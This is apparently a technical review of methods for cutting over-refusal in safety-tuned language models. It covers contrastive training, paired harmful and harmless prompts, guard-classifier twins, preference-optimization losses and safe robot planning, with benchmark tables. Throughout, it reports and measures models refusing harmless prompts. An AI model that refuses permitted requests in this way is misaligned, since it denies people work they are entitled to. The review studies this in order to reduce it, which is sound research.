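DCR's XSTest score is weak evidence of how it performs on new prompts, because the contrastive stage used all 250 of the benchmark's safe prompts. The table therefore lists XSTest separately from the average of four other over-refusal benchmarks (CoCoNot, OR-Bench, OKTest and PHTest). Safety is the share of responses to 938 harmful prompts that Llama Guard judged safe. Quality is how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to those of the model with refusal training alone.

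| Model | Method | XSTest answered | Other four answered | Safety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Refusal training alone | 73% | 77.5% | 72% | 50.0% |
| | XSTest prompts added | 75% | 77.5% | 77% | 50.1% |
| | Surgical | 81% | 67.5% | 78% | 40.2% |
| | SCANS | 83% | 87.5% | 65% | 47.0% |
| | DCR | 98% | 88.3% | 81% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal training alone | 66% | 72.0% | 95% | 50.0% |
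| | XSTest prompts added | 74% | 77.5% | 95% | 49.9% |
| | Surgical | 93% | 88.0% | 93% | 35.7% |
| | SCANS | 84% | 82.5% | 94% | 45.5% |
| | DCR | 93% | 88.0% | 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal training alone | 79% | 81.8% | 93% | 50.0% |
| | XSTest prompts added | 84% | 81.8% | 91% | 49.7% |
| | Surgical | 72% | 79.3% | 91% | 46.2% |
| | SCANS | 84% | 88.3% | 88% | 45.5% |
| | DCR | 93% | 91.5% | 91% | 46.0% |

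On the other four benchmarks, DCR answered 10 to 16 points more prompts than refusal training alone. Safety rose by 9 points in the smallest model and fell by 1 or 2 points in the others, so the models got better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart. DCR's advantage over the best competing method was much smaller. Surgical tied with DCR on Qwen2.5-7B but gave worse answers, and SCANS came within a point on Qwen2.5-1.5B but was much less safe. DCR also lowered answer quality in the larger models, whose answers lost slightly more than half of the quality comparisons. Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, fell from 45% to 39%.

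The compliance figures come from a filter for refusal phrases. When GPT-5.1 judged the answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average on the other four benchmarks was 90% for DCR, 88% for SCANS and 74% for refusal training alone. The paper gives DCR's OR-Bench score for this model as 83% in some tables and 93% in others. The table above uses 83% because it is closer to the 80% that both AI judges gave.

The two contrastive sets came from different sources, so the model could have learned to distinguish XSTest's short, handwritten questions from Anthropic's data by style. XSTest's unsafe prompts are a good check, because most are minimal edits of the safe ones and DCR did not train on them. Refusal training after the contrastive stage made Qwen2.5-1.5B more likely to refuse the unsafe prompts but not the safe ones. Style alone can't explain this, though the researchers report the check only for their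 smallest model.

### A less favourable test on chat models

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, retrained DCR as a baseline for their method, GOAL. They started from chat models that already had safety training. Their SFT baseline used 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts, and 100 seemingly harmful prompts with helpful answers. For DCR's contrastive stage, they drew 250 seemingly harmful prompts from OR-Bench, XSTest and PHTest.

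The table gives the average share of prompts the models answered on OKTest and CoCoNot, and the share of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful prompts they handled safely. OKTest and CoCoNot supplied no training prompts.

| Model | Answered: SFT | Answered: DCR | Answered: GOAL | Safe: SFT | Safe: DCR | Safe: GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 77.8% | 82.6% | 87.7% | 96% | 89% | 97% |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.6% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
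| Llama-2-13B | 89.5% | 86.4% | 93.0% | 97% | 94% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 95.4% | 97.4% | 98% | 95% | 98% |

Across all five over-refusal benchmarks and four models, DCR beat SFT in only 7 of 20 comparisons, and four of those wins were with Gemma. It was also less safe than SFT on every model. The test may be unfair to DCR, which is meant to be applied before a model learns to refuse. But many developers start from chat models, and for them these results favour adding harmless prompts that look harmful, paired with helpful answers, to the SFT data.

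Chen and colleagues suggest that separating hidden states may not be enough because refusals resemble one another, so their gradients add up instead of cancelling. In Llama-2-7B, just ten directions contained 78% of the gradient energy (the sum of squared gradient entries) for harmful prompts with refusals. The figure was 57% for ordinary prompts with the same refusals and 29% for ordinary prompts with helpful answers. The concentration therefore comes partly from the repetitive wording of refusals and partly from the harmful prompts.

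GOAL removes the part of each seemingly harmful prompt's SFT update that lies along these ten directions, and adds a contrastive loss at the final layer. For 70% to 76% of held-out prompts, the removed part raised the log probability of a refusal more than that of the helpful answer, even though it came from training on the helpful answer. Yuan and colleagues' condition for likelihood displacement has the same form, requiring the inner product of two gradients to exceed the squared length of one of them.

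On the Gemma and Llama models, the contrastive loss alone improved on SFT by an average of 1 to 5 points across the five over-refusal benchmarks. Combined with the change to the updates, it improved on SFT by 5 to 10 points.

### Opposite labels on similar prompts

A small calculation shows what similarity does to a tight pair of prompts. Suppose each prompt's refusal score has a gradient of length 1, and k is the dot product of the two gradients. The harmful prompt pushes towards refusing with a strength of 0.5, and its harmless twin pushes towards answering with the same strength. With a learning rate of 1, the first step changes the refusal scores as follows:

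| k | Harmful prompt, trained alone | Harmless twin, not in training | Harmful prompt, both in training | Harmless twin, both in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.45 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |

When k is high, training on the harmful prompt alone also raises refusals on its harmless twin. Adding the twin to training prevents this, but the gap between the two scores grows only an eighth as fast at k = 0.9 as at k = 0.2. If k is 1, the model learns nothing from the pair. The model can therefore learn slowly from a pair with high k, under DPO as well as SFT, as Razin and colleagues' analysis of interfering prompts also implies.

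Training on opposite labels may itself lower k by changing the hidden states. The weight given to the harmless prompts probably matters a great deal. In Lu and colleagues' version with added XSTest prompts, those prompts made up only 250 of more than 21,000 examples, and the trained models still refused 16% to 26% of them. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* greatly reduced over-refusal with a similar number of matched prompts and no contrastive stage, but it gave the harmless data four times the weight of the harmful data.

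Too many harmless prompts may weaken refusals instead. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (Lu, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) describes adding 3,335 harmless prompts that contained sensitive words from 1,000 harmful ones. Llama 7B was less safe when trained with these additions than without them. The researchers suspect that machine-written data lowered the model's quality, but opposing labels on prompts that share words would have a similar effect.

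A contrastive stage could make near-identical pairs easier to learn from, since Circle loss puts the most weight on the prompts that the model represents most similarly. Using matched prompts from one source would also remove the style difference between DCR's two sets. Lu and colleagues tested neither matched pairs in the contrastive stage nor DPO after it, although their method allows both.

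## Harmful and harmless requests about the same subject

A boundary pair consists of a harmful and a harmless prompt on the same subject that differ in what the user asks for. *Safety for Whom?*, a paper by researchers at Multiverse Computing, used such pairs to train the open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics, as the operator of a civics tutor might want. The researchers then tested the model on pairs it had not seen. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals and a separate penalty on harmless prompts, so the study provides evidence about paired data but not about pairwise losses.

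### From one political request to a pair

The harmful training prompts came from an automated process that divided politics into subtopics and then into specific points. For each point, it wrote requests in the voices of 38 personas, from moderates to several kinds of radical. A second process turned a harmful prompt into two new prompts about the same event or institution. One is a request for facts, history or an explanation, and the other is a request for persuasion, propaganda, incitement or something similar, which may be a clear or borderline case.

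One pair of prompts is about the Australian Border Force and the refugee policy of 2020. The harmless prompt asks what role the agency played in carrying out the policy. The harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. The study's rules forbid this, though many people would call it an ordinary opinion piece.

In both published examples, the harmless prompt is a question and the harmful prompt is an instruction to argue for something. If most pairs follow this pattern, a model could use grammar to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Testing it on requests for a neutral summary phrased as instructions, or requests for propaganda phrased as questions, would show whether it does, but the researchers report no separate scores for such prompts.

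### Training each side

To get refusals, the researchers gave Qwen each harmful prompt with an added instruction to refuse. They kept a response if WildGuard, a safety classifier, labeled it a refusal. They then used SFT to train Qwen to give that response without the added instruction.

On harmless prompts, they penalized the model for drifting away from the original Qwen. The penalty is a quantity called the forward KL divergence:

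penalty = average over t of Σ π₀(v|t) · log( π₀(v|t) / π(v|t) )

where

- t is a position in the response;
- the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary;
- π₀(v|t) and π(v|t) are the probabilities that the original model and the model in training give to v at that position.

The penalty is zero when the original and trained models agree. If the original model would begin a refusal with probability 0.02 and the trained model with probability 0.5, that position contributes at least 0.59.

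This method can stop refusals from spreading to harmless prompts, but it cannot remove refusals the original model already gave. Qwen had few to remove, since it refused only 2% of XSTest's safe prompts before training. A model that starts with strong refusal triggers would need training on helpful answers instead.

The main experiment added the harmless request from each of 4,986 boundary pairs to a dataset with 32,405 harmful prompts. It left the pairs' harmful requests out of training, but the original harmful prompts from which the pairs were derived covered the same subjects.

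### Results on 1,539 held-out pairs

The researchers made the test pairs from 1,540 harmful prompts, one of which gave no usable pair. An earlier version of their process had written these prompts, using different subtopics and without controlling length. WildGuard judged whether each response was a refusal, and a response counted as an answer unless WildGuard's output contained a clear "yes". The table compares the models after four passes over the training data.

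| Test prompts | Refused without the harmless halves in training | Refused with them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 32.94% (507) | 4.16% (64) | 443 fewer wrongful refusals |
| Harmful | 91.88% (1,414) | 87.72% (1,350) | 64 fewer correct refusals |

Adding the harmless halves of the pairs removed about seven wrongful refusals for each correct refusal lost. The paper scores harmful and harmless requests separately, but the totals imply that the model handled both requests correctly in at most 67% of pairs without the harmless halves and at least 84% with them.

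A general drop in caution cannot easily explain this. The odds of refusing a harmless prompt fell by a factor of about 11. If the odds of refusing a harmful prompt had fallen by the same factor, the model would have refused about 50% of harmful prompts instead of 87.72%.

The test is not fully independent of the training data. The same process produced the training and test pairs, the researchers did not finish checking the two sets for near-duplicates, and WildGuard both filtered the training refusals and scored the test.

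They repeated the comparison on two models after 12 passes, using harmless halves whose answers WildGuard had checked. These runs also used a different set of refusals, in which prompts that Qwen had failed to refuse received a generic refusal written for another prompt. The last column is the average share of unsafe responses on three general safety benchmarks.

| Model | Harmless halves in training | Harmful halves refused | Harmless halves refused | XSTest safe prompts refused | Unsafe responses |
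|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 90.6% | 53.0% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| | Yes | 87.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 85.3% | 82.0% | 18.0% | 45.5% |
| | Yes | 81.0% | 28.7% | 19.2% | 44.0% |

Wrongful refusals fell by about 50 points in both models, far more than the largest difference between two random seeds (6.5 points). Correct refusals also fell. That drop is close to the largest seed difference for correct refusals (3.1 points), but it appears in all three comparisons.

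The XSTest results hardly change. The pairs taught the models where to stop refusing political requests but had no visible effect on how they responded to other harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A developer would therefore probably need boundary pairs for every subject where a model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers also built a dataset about religion but have not tested it, so all the evidence comes from one topic.

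### Training on refusals alone

Training on refusals alone produced the lowest rate of unsafe responses. In these runs, the researchers retried with stronger instructions whenever Qwen failed to refuse. After one attempt, 8,009 harmful prompts (19.88%) had no refusal to train on, and the retries reduced this to 79 (0.20%).

After four passes, Qwen refused 84.75% of forbidden political requests, up from 9.47%. Unsafe responses on the three general benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, although the refusals in training were all about politics. But refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 2% to 74%. Much of the apparent gain in general safety probably came from refusing anything that sounded dangerous.

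When the training data included boundary prompts and 5,000 general harmless prompts, the XSTest figure after 12 passes was 9%, and 19% of responses on the general benchmarks were unsafe, which means most of the extra safety was lost. The two runs also used different sets of refusals, so the harmless data may not account for the whole difference.

General harmless prompts were not a substitute for the boundary prompts. When trained with about 5,000 general prompts and no boundary prompts, Qwen still refused 31% of the harmless halves after 12 passes, compared with 1.8% when trained with both. The run with both had twice as much harmless data, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the subject of the prompts matters as well as their number.

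General prompts helped on XSTest, particularly when Qwen had written the answers. Replacing outside answers with Qwen's own checked ones lowered XSTest refusals from 15.2% to 5.2%. This changed both the source of the answers and the checking, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Harmless twins in a safety classifier

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard model, a classifier that labels a user's prompt as safe or unsafe before a chat model receives it. The company Astroware AI trained two versions, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, using SFT on the labels. A guard model doesn't write refusals, but it also has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones about the same subject.

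The developers divided their safety policy into 2,940 narrow subcategories and paired each harmful one with a harmless counterpart. For example, they paired a request about using accelerants to commit arson with one about analysing a fire investigation report. The harmless counterpart keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose, such as legal, historical or forensic work. The source data contains 155,769 of these counterparts.

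A model could learn to predict the label from such purposes. The developers partly address this by adding the same disguises, including role play and claims of an educational purpose, to both halves of each pair, so that a disguise doesn't predict the label. They also keep both halves, with all their variants and translations, in the same part of the data, so that the test set never contains the twin of a training prompt.

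The smaller model averaged 90.9 over seven benchmarks on F1, a score out of 100 that combines how many harmful prompts a classifier catches with how often its warnings are right, while the best competing open model averaged 87.0. HaloGuard wrongly flagged 4.3% of safe prompts. The developers did not train a version without the twins, so the twins' contribution to these results is unknown. The training data also drew on the published training sets of several of the same benchmarks. The developers used XSTest prompts as models for training data and report no score on XSTest, which would have been a natural test for keyword shortcuts.

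The clearest evidence of shortcuts comes from a classifier that treated a language, rather than a keyword, as a sign of harm. An early version of the data included translations of only the harmful prompts, and the classifier trained on it rated a Chinese sentence about nice weather as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then translated both halves of each pair. The table shows how often the final models wrongly flagged safe prompts.

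| Language group | 0.8B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 16.1% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% |

For most groups, the rate is now close to or below the rate for English, but two groups still have a serious problem. The developers attribute these errors to the small share of harmful examples in those languages, which is doubtful because the share was even smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. HaloGuard is good evidence that one-sided data can create a shortcut, but weaker evidence that twins remove one, because the problem in those two groups persisted despite balanced translations and nobody measured the effect on keywords separately.

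### Two DPO pairs with opposite choices

DPO can use a boundary pair without any change to its loss. Let y₁ be the right response to prompt x₁, and y₂ the right response to a similar prompt x₂. Let g(x, y) be how much the log probability of y after x has risen since training began. The developer makes one preference pair for each prompt and swaps the labels:

loss = −log σ(β · m₁) − log σ(β · m₂)

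where

- m₁ = g(x₁, y₁) − g(x₁, y₂);
- m₂ = g(x₂, y₂) − g(x₂, y₁).

Each margin compares two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels as usual. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for models that answer questions about images. The two inputs are similar images with the same question, and each image's answer is the rejected response for the other.

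They also add a penalty of (m₁ − m₂)², arguing that nearly identical inputs should produce similar margins. This could help with refusals because, in the earlier two-feature model, DPO is slow to weaken an existing refusal trigger, and the penalty would also push the trigger down as soon as the two margins differed.

Reusing the two responses in this way works better for images than for refusals. In the Border Force example, y₂ would be a factual account of the agency's role. When the prompt requests a condemnation, this design would mark that account as rejected, even though it would be a harmless reply and arguably a better one than a refusal. Giving each prompt its own refusal and its own compliant answer would be better.

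Rejected responses are easier to collect for a narrow policy than they were for Apertus. Qwen originally refused fewer than 10% of the forbidden political requests, so its ordinary replies could supply most of the rejected responses.

### Fixing the response and comparing prompts

A loss can also keep the response fixed and compare how well it fits different prompts. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) developed such a loss in *mDPO* after training Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model for images and text, with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs. The model scored about the same on a test of invented details when they removed all the images from the training data. It could apparently learn which answers people preferred without using the images. Similarly, if every chosen response in a safety dataset is a refusal, a model might learn to prefer refusals regardless of the prompt.

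Their method, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss:

−log σ( β · [g(x₁, y) − g(x₂, y)] ) − log σ( β · g(x₁, y) )

Here x₁ is the question with the original image, x₂ is the same question with a worse image, and y is the chosen answer. The first term rewards the model for raising the answer's probability more with the original image than with the worse one. The second term, an anchor, discourages the model from lowering the answer's probability below its starting point.

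The table shows how often descriptions mentioned an object that was not in the picture.

| Training | Bunny, 3B | LLaVA, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 54.7% |
| DPO | 44.3% | 49.0% |
| mDPO | 27.0% | 35.7% |
| mDPO without the image comparison | 40.3% | – |
| mDPO without the anchor | 34.3% | – |

The image comparison helped more than the anchor did. Some of Bunny's gain may come from less complete responses, since the share of the objects in the images that its responses included fell from 75.6% to 67.4% on another benchmark.

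The choice of the worse image also affected the result. A random crop of less than 20% of the original gave the 27.0% in the table, compared with 32.3% for slight distortions that left the content recognizable and 40.7% for an unrelated image. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated images are too easy to tell apart, and that distorted ones may not be clearly worse. A prompt comparison for refusals would likewise probably need two prompts that share a subject but clearly call for different responses.

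In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) make the same case for closely matched images. Generated or retrieved images often differ from the original in style, so a model can reject them without checking the relevant detail. They therefore edited one detail of each image and changed as little else as possible. They report that these edited images improved several training methods besides their own.

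Deng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both object to the theory behind mDPO's prompt comparison. Because the two inputs differ, Z(x) does not cancel, and the exact loss would be

−log σ( β · [g(x₁, y) − g(x₂, y)] + β · log( Z(x₁)/Z(x₂) ) )

mDPO leaves out the last part, which can shift the target for each pair by a different, unknown amount. For refusals, the shift could be large. Z(x) is high when the reference model tends to give good responses to x. If that model answers both halves of a boundary pair, its responses are good for the harmless half and bad for the harmful one.

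To avoid this, Deng and colleagues show the model both images at once and tell it which one to use. The chosen and rejected answers then follow exactly the same input.

Using the same response for both requests creates another difficulty when that response is a refusal. A refusal that names the harmful act would never be a natural reply to the harmless request, so training the model to make it less likely there teaches little. Generic refusals would work better for this comparison, but other experiments have linked them to more over-refusal.

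### Input-output preference optimization

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, combine both kinds of comparison. Their method, input-output preference optimization (IOPO), contrasts the two matched combinations of prompt and response with the two mismatched ones:

loss = −log σ( β · [g(x₁, y₁) + g(x₂, y₂) − g(x₁, y₂) − g(x₂, y₁)] )

Each prompt appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so both Z terms cancel. The quantity in square brackets is m₁ + m₂, although the paper presents the loss as a mixture of response comparisons and prompt comparisons. IOPO therefore contains the same four terms as two DPO pairs with opposite choices. The only difference is that IOPO adds the margins before applying σ.

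That difference matters for refusals. Suppose x₁ is harmful and x₂ harmless, with β at 0.1:

| What the model learned | m₁ | m₂ | Two DPO pairs | IOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1.386 | 0.693 |
| Both prompts | +20 | +20 | 0.254 | 0.018 |
| To refuse both more often | +40 | −40 | 4.036 | 0.693 |
| The harmful prompt, at the expense of the harmless one | +60 | −20 | 2.129 | 0.018 |

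With two DPO pairs, the loss rises sharply when the model starts to refuse the harmless prompt, whereas with IOPO, progress on one prompt can offset a worse response to the other.

In the two-feature model, m₁ + m₂ equals the change in w_d, the weight on harmful intent. The shared wording and the general tendency to refuse cancel out. IOPO would then neither strengthen nor weaken a refusal trigger. It would still train the model on markers, which occur in only one of the two prompts.

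Zhang and colleagues tested the method on instructions with several constraints, such as a required length, tone or format. A larger model added, removed or revised constraints until the original response no longer satisfied them, then wrote a new response that did. The table gives the average of eight scores from four benchmarks. The middle rows all come from DPO or its variants. These runs used the same pairs, except for ordinary DPO, which used rejected responses that the larger model had deliberately made worse.

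| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 61.3 |
| Ordinary DPO | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| Opposite choices for the two prompts | 65.2 | 70.6 |
| Fixed response, prompts compared | 64.6 | 70.7 |
| IOPO | 66.7 | 72.0 |

All three ways of using paired prompts beat ordinary DPO, by 0.7 to 2.8 points. Comparing prompts with a fixed response did about as well as using opposite choices, so the uncancelled Z term seems to have done little harm here. Similarly, a shortened version of IOPO that leaves the same term uncancelled scored only 0.48 points below the full version on average.

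IOPO beat opposite choices by 1.4 to 1.5 points. Since the two losses contain the same terms, the gain must come from the way IOPO combines them. Its updates may shrink sooner once the model does well on both prompts, which would limit overtraining. IOPO needs about twice as much memory as DPO, and training took 34 hours instead of 26.

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) criticizes IOPO for requiring a perfect response to each of two carefully constructed prompts. The paper's method instead samples a response and reverses any constraint the response fails to meet, so that the revised prompt fits the response. A safety developer could adapt this method by taking an unnecessary refusal and rewriting the prompt so that refusing is correct.

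None of these experiments on prompt comparisons measured refusals. For a model that already refuses too much, two DPO pairs with opposite choices seem like the better starting point, because their loss penalizes refusing the harmless prompt even when the model handles the harmful one well.

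## Safe and unsafe actions from the same situation

An agent can cause harm while doing a harmless task. In IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks, a robot may wipe a running fan with a wet paper towel, or clean the fan properly and leave the sink on. Refusing the request would be wrong, so the model has to learn to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones, rather than safe prompts from unsafe ones. Lee and colleagues train a robot's planner to do this with branch pairs, in which a safe and an unsafe action follow from the same situation.

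### Rolling back to the decisive step

The planner is Qwen3-VL-32B, a model that handles images and text. At each step it sees the scene and the actions so far, and picks one action, such as wiping an object or switching it off. SafeBranch turns the planner's own mistakes into pairs:

1. The planner attempts a task. Rules written for the benchmark check each action before it happens, and check the final state once the planner declares the task done.
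2. When the planner breaks a rule, GPT-4o acts as a critic. It writes a short hint and, if the hazard only shows at the end, works out which step to change.
3. The simulator returns to the moment before that step, and the planner chooses again with the hint in its prompt.
4. The researchers delete the hint and pair the new action with the original one.

In the fan task, the planner soaked a paper towel and proposed wiping the fan while it was running. The critic hinted that it should turn the fan off first, and the planner did so. The planner then wiped the fan and declared the task done with the sink still on, so the critic had it add a final step to turn the sink off.

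The planner could also choose again without a hint, but it would usually repeat its mistake. With the same computing time, SafeBranch produced about 5.2 times as many usable pairs as this repeated sampling.

The hint must be removed from the training prompts because the robot will not have a critic in use. A planner that trains with hints can learn to act safely only when it gets one. Lee and colleagues tested this by keeping hints in the training prompts but not in the test prompts. The planner then completed 13.8% of tasks safely instead of 28.1%. With SFT alone, the rate fell from 21.9% to zero. One planner trained with hints justified an action by citing guidance that was no longer in its prompt.

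With the hint deleted, the planner may assign the safe action a low probability, so the researchers begin with a short round of SFT on the safe actions.

### From 853 alarms to 475 pairs

Over 608 runs, the rules triggered 853 alarms, 268 before an action and 585 at the end of a run. These led to 753 pairs, or 743 after the researchers merged duplicates. An AI judge accepted 675. It required that the situation justify the safe action without the hint, that the robot be able to carry out the action and still make progress, and that the action remove the hazard. The researchers then reviewed the accepted pairs themselves and kept 633. They set aside the 158 from test tasks and trained on the other 475.

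The filters removed 110 of the 743 candidates, including 67 in which the "safe" action was identical to the unsafe one, but they may have missed less obvious failures. In 390 of the candidates, the hazard depended on something earlier in the run, and only 255 of the new attempts from those points avoided it. Even if all 110 removed candidates came from the 135 unsuccessful attempts, 25 of those attempts still contributed a pair to the final 633. Such a pair can still be useful if the new action was right and the planner made another mistake later.

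### Why whole runs make poor pairs

If a developer skips the rollback and compares a whole safe run with a whole unsafe one, the margin is a sum over every action in both. Suppose the safe run also opens a different cupboard first and fetches the objects in a different order. If the model learns these incidental differences until they add 56 to the margin, the σ factor in DPO's update drops from 0.5 to 0.004 when β is 0.1. Training on that pair then almost stops, even if the model has not learned the one action that made the run safe.

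Lee and colleagues tested two kinds of whole-run pairs. Both kinds paired a safe run with an unsafe one, but the second also required both runs to complete the task. The first two result columns below come from 32 test tasks. ObjectShift adds an object to the scene in 147 tasks, and TaskShift changes the object the robot has to handle in 138 tasks.

| Training | Completed, of 32 | Completed safely, of 32 | ObjectShift, completed | ObjectShift, safely | TaskShift, completed | TaskShift, safely |
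|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1 | 89.9% | 5.1% | 80.3% | 4.8% |
| SFT on safe actions | 19 | 7 | 71.4% | 34.7% | 75.5% | 43.4% |
| DPO on whole runs | 21 | 0 | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.8% | 7.5% |
| DPO on whole runs, both successful | 19 | 0 | 79.6% | 9.7% | 77.4% | 6.3% |
| SFT, then DPO on branch pairs | 19 | 9 | 81.9% | 35.5% | 69.4% | 46.9% |
| APO-zero on branch pairs | 21 | 7 | 79.6% | 30.6% | 87.0% | 39.1% |
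| SFT, then APO-zero on branch pairs | 18 | 4 | 72.8% | 21.1% | 89.1% | 23.9% |

Training on branch pairs clearly worked better than training on whole-run pairs on all three test sets. In the task with the peach and the dirty plate, the planner trained on whole-run pairs put the peach on the plate without wiping it and stopped. The SFT planner wiped the plate but then kept placing the peach. Only the planner trained on branch pairs completed every step in order and finished.

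The shared situation may not fully explain the gain. GPT-4o's hints helped produce the safe actions in the branch pairs, while the whole-run pairs used the planner's own safe runs, which were probably rare and may have been safe partly by luck. SFT on safe actions reached 7 of 32 without contrasting them with unsafe ones, so good examples of safe actions seem to account for most of the gain. A cleaner test would let the robot finish the task after each rollback and build the whole-run pairs from those runs.

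The evidence that branch pairs improve on SFT is much weaker. The difference is two tasks on the main test set, about one on ObjectShift and about five on TaskShift. Branch pairs look better on safety recall, the share of safety conditions that the robot met, with 58.9% on ObjectShift and 79.5% on TaskShift, compared with 39.0% and 68.9% after SFT. But the paper's breakdown by type of hazard gives 337 of 630 conditions, or 53.5%, for the two shifted sets together. That is lower than the branch-pair figure for either set, so the two calculations must count conditions differently.

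ObjectShift has at most two versions of each original task, so the 32 test tasks could supply no more than 64 of its 147 tasks. Many of the rest are probably variations on training tasks. A good score on those shows that the planner can handle a changed scene, which is easier than recognizing a hazard in a new task.

### The cost, and the choice of checkpoint

Safety training made the robot finish fewer tasks. Completion fell from 21 to 19 on the main test, by 8 points on ObjectShift and by 11 on TaskShift. On the main test, the planner trained on branch pairs failed to finish 13 tasks and finished 10 unsafely. It left a hazard behind in 9 of those 10.

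The score of 9 also depends on when training stopped. The researchers saved several checkpoints of each planner and reported the one that completed the most test tasks safely, instead of choosing it on a separate set. They did this for every method, so the comparison isn't one-sided, but all the scores are inflated. The planner trained on branch pairs completed 28.1% of tasks safely at step 30, 16.1% at step 50 and 3.4% at step 150. From step 50 onwards it stayed below the best SFT result of 21.9%. DPO on branch pairs without the initial SFT peaked later, at 25.0%, and stayed at 18.8% in its last two checkpoints. Each method had only one training run, so step 30 might not be the best stopping point in another run.

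APO-zero is the loss that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed to raise the chosen response's probability. It clearly beat DPO with CLAIR's revisions, but not here. Without the initial SFT, APO-zero completed 7 tasks safely and DPO completed 8. With SFT first, APO-zero did worse than SFT alone. This suggests that displacement was not DPO's main problem on these pairs, though Lee and colleagues do not report the probabilities of the chosen actions. On TaskShift, APO-zero without SFT may be preferable for some uses, since it completed 87.0% of tasks and was only 8 points behind on safe completion.

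A critic that checks every step is still safer than a trained planner. With GPT-4o as the critic, the untrained robot safely completed 13 of the 32 tasks, and 52.4% and 61.6% of the shifted tasks. SafeBranch avoids those checks, but it needs a simulator that can return to an exact earlier state, because a real robot cannot undo mistakes such as a spill.

The researchers also adapted the method to SafetyALFRED, a collection of recorded household episodes. They couldn't roll these back, so at each hazardous step they gave the planner the type of hazard as a hint and prompted it for a new action. Training on 367 such pairs raised the share of hazards the planner handled correctly from 27.4% to 43.8%. For property damage, the rate rose from 3.4% to 42.8%. The method produced no pairs about spoiled food, and the rate for that hazard stayed at 7.9%. The boundary pairs about politics had a similarly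 narrow effect.

### Single actions without a rollback

Rollback is unnecessary if someone has already recorded good actions. In *Agentic-DPO*, Chen and Yuille (2026) sample four actions from the model in training at each step of an expert run. They discard any that match the expert's action and use the most likely of the rest as the rejected response. The model never carries out the sampled actions, so the environment doesn't have to run during training.

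DPO could learn from either the decision in a tool call or the format it is written in. Chen and Yuille therefore write both actions in a pair in the same format, vary that format at random from pair to pair, and sometimes rename the tools. They also add an SFT term with a weight of 0.5 to stop the expert's action from losing probability.

Removing the SFT term lowered a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on StableToolBench, a test of tool use, from 90.9% to 72.5%. This drop is consistent with displacement, but the paper does not report the actions' probabilities. Removing the format changes lowered accuracy on the ordinary test only slightly, to 88.0%, but lowered it from 85.5% to 76.6% on prompts with altered tool names, formats or descriptions.

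The contrast itself helped most on τ-bench retail, where an agent handles requests from simulated customers. The table shows success rates for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| SFT | 21.7% |
| SFT with varied formats | 23.8% |
| DPO on whole runs | 20.9% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 40.0% |
| Agentic-DPO | 41.4% |

Here DPO on single actions gained nearly 18 points over SFT with the same variety of formats, a much clearer advantage than in SafeBranch. Each DPO training step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a reinforcement learning step took 13.6 times as long. Whole-run pairs do not always perform this poorly. On StableToolBench, the same model scored 92.5% with them and 94.1% with Agentic-DPO.

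These experiments measured skill rather than safety, and the recipe would need changes to teach the latter. The rejected action only has to differ from the expert's, so it may be a reasonable alternative or a harmless slip. A safety developer would have to check that it is unsafe. Expert runs also contain few dangerous situations, because a careful expert avoids them. SafeBranch finds such situations by letting the planner make mistakes.

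### Comparing whole runs in reinforcement learning

Whole-run comparisons can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, as they do in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026). The paper's agent makes a plan, writes a safety check if it chooses to, and then calls a tool. One of the tools is refusal, which ends the run. The agent attempts each task four times, and an AI judge compares every pair of attempts. An attempt earns one point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie. The reward also includes terms for correct format and brevity.

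AgentHarm, one of the tests, has harmful and harmless tasks that differ only in intent.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before | After | Harmless tasks refused, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 87% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% | 89% | 13% | 23% |
| Phi-4 | 94% | 88% | 43% | 19% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 98% | 98% | 34% | 39% |

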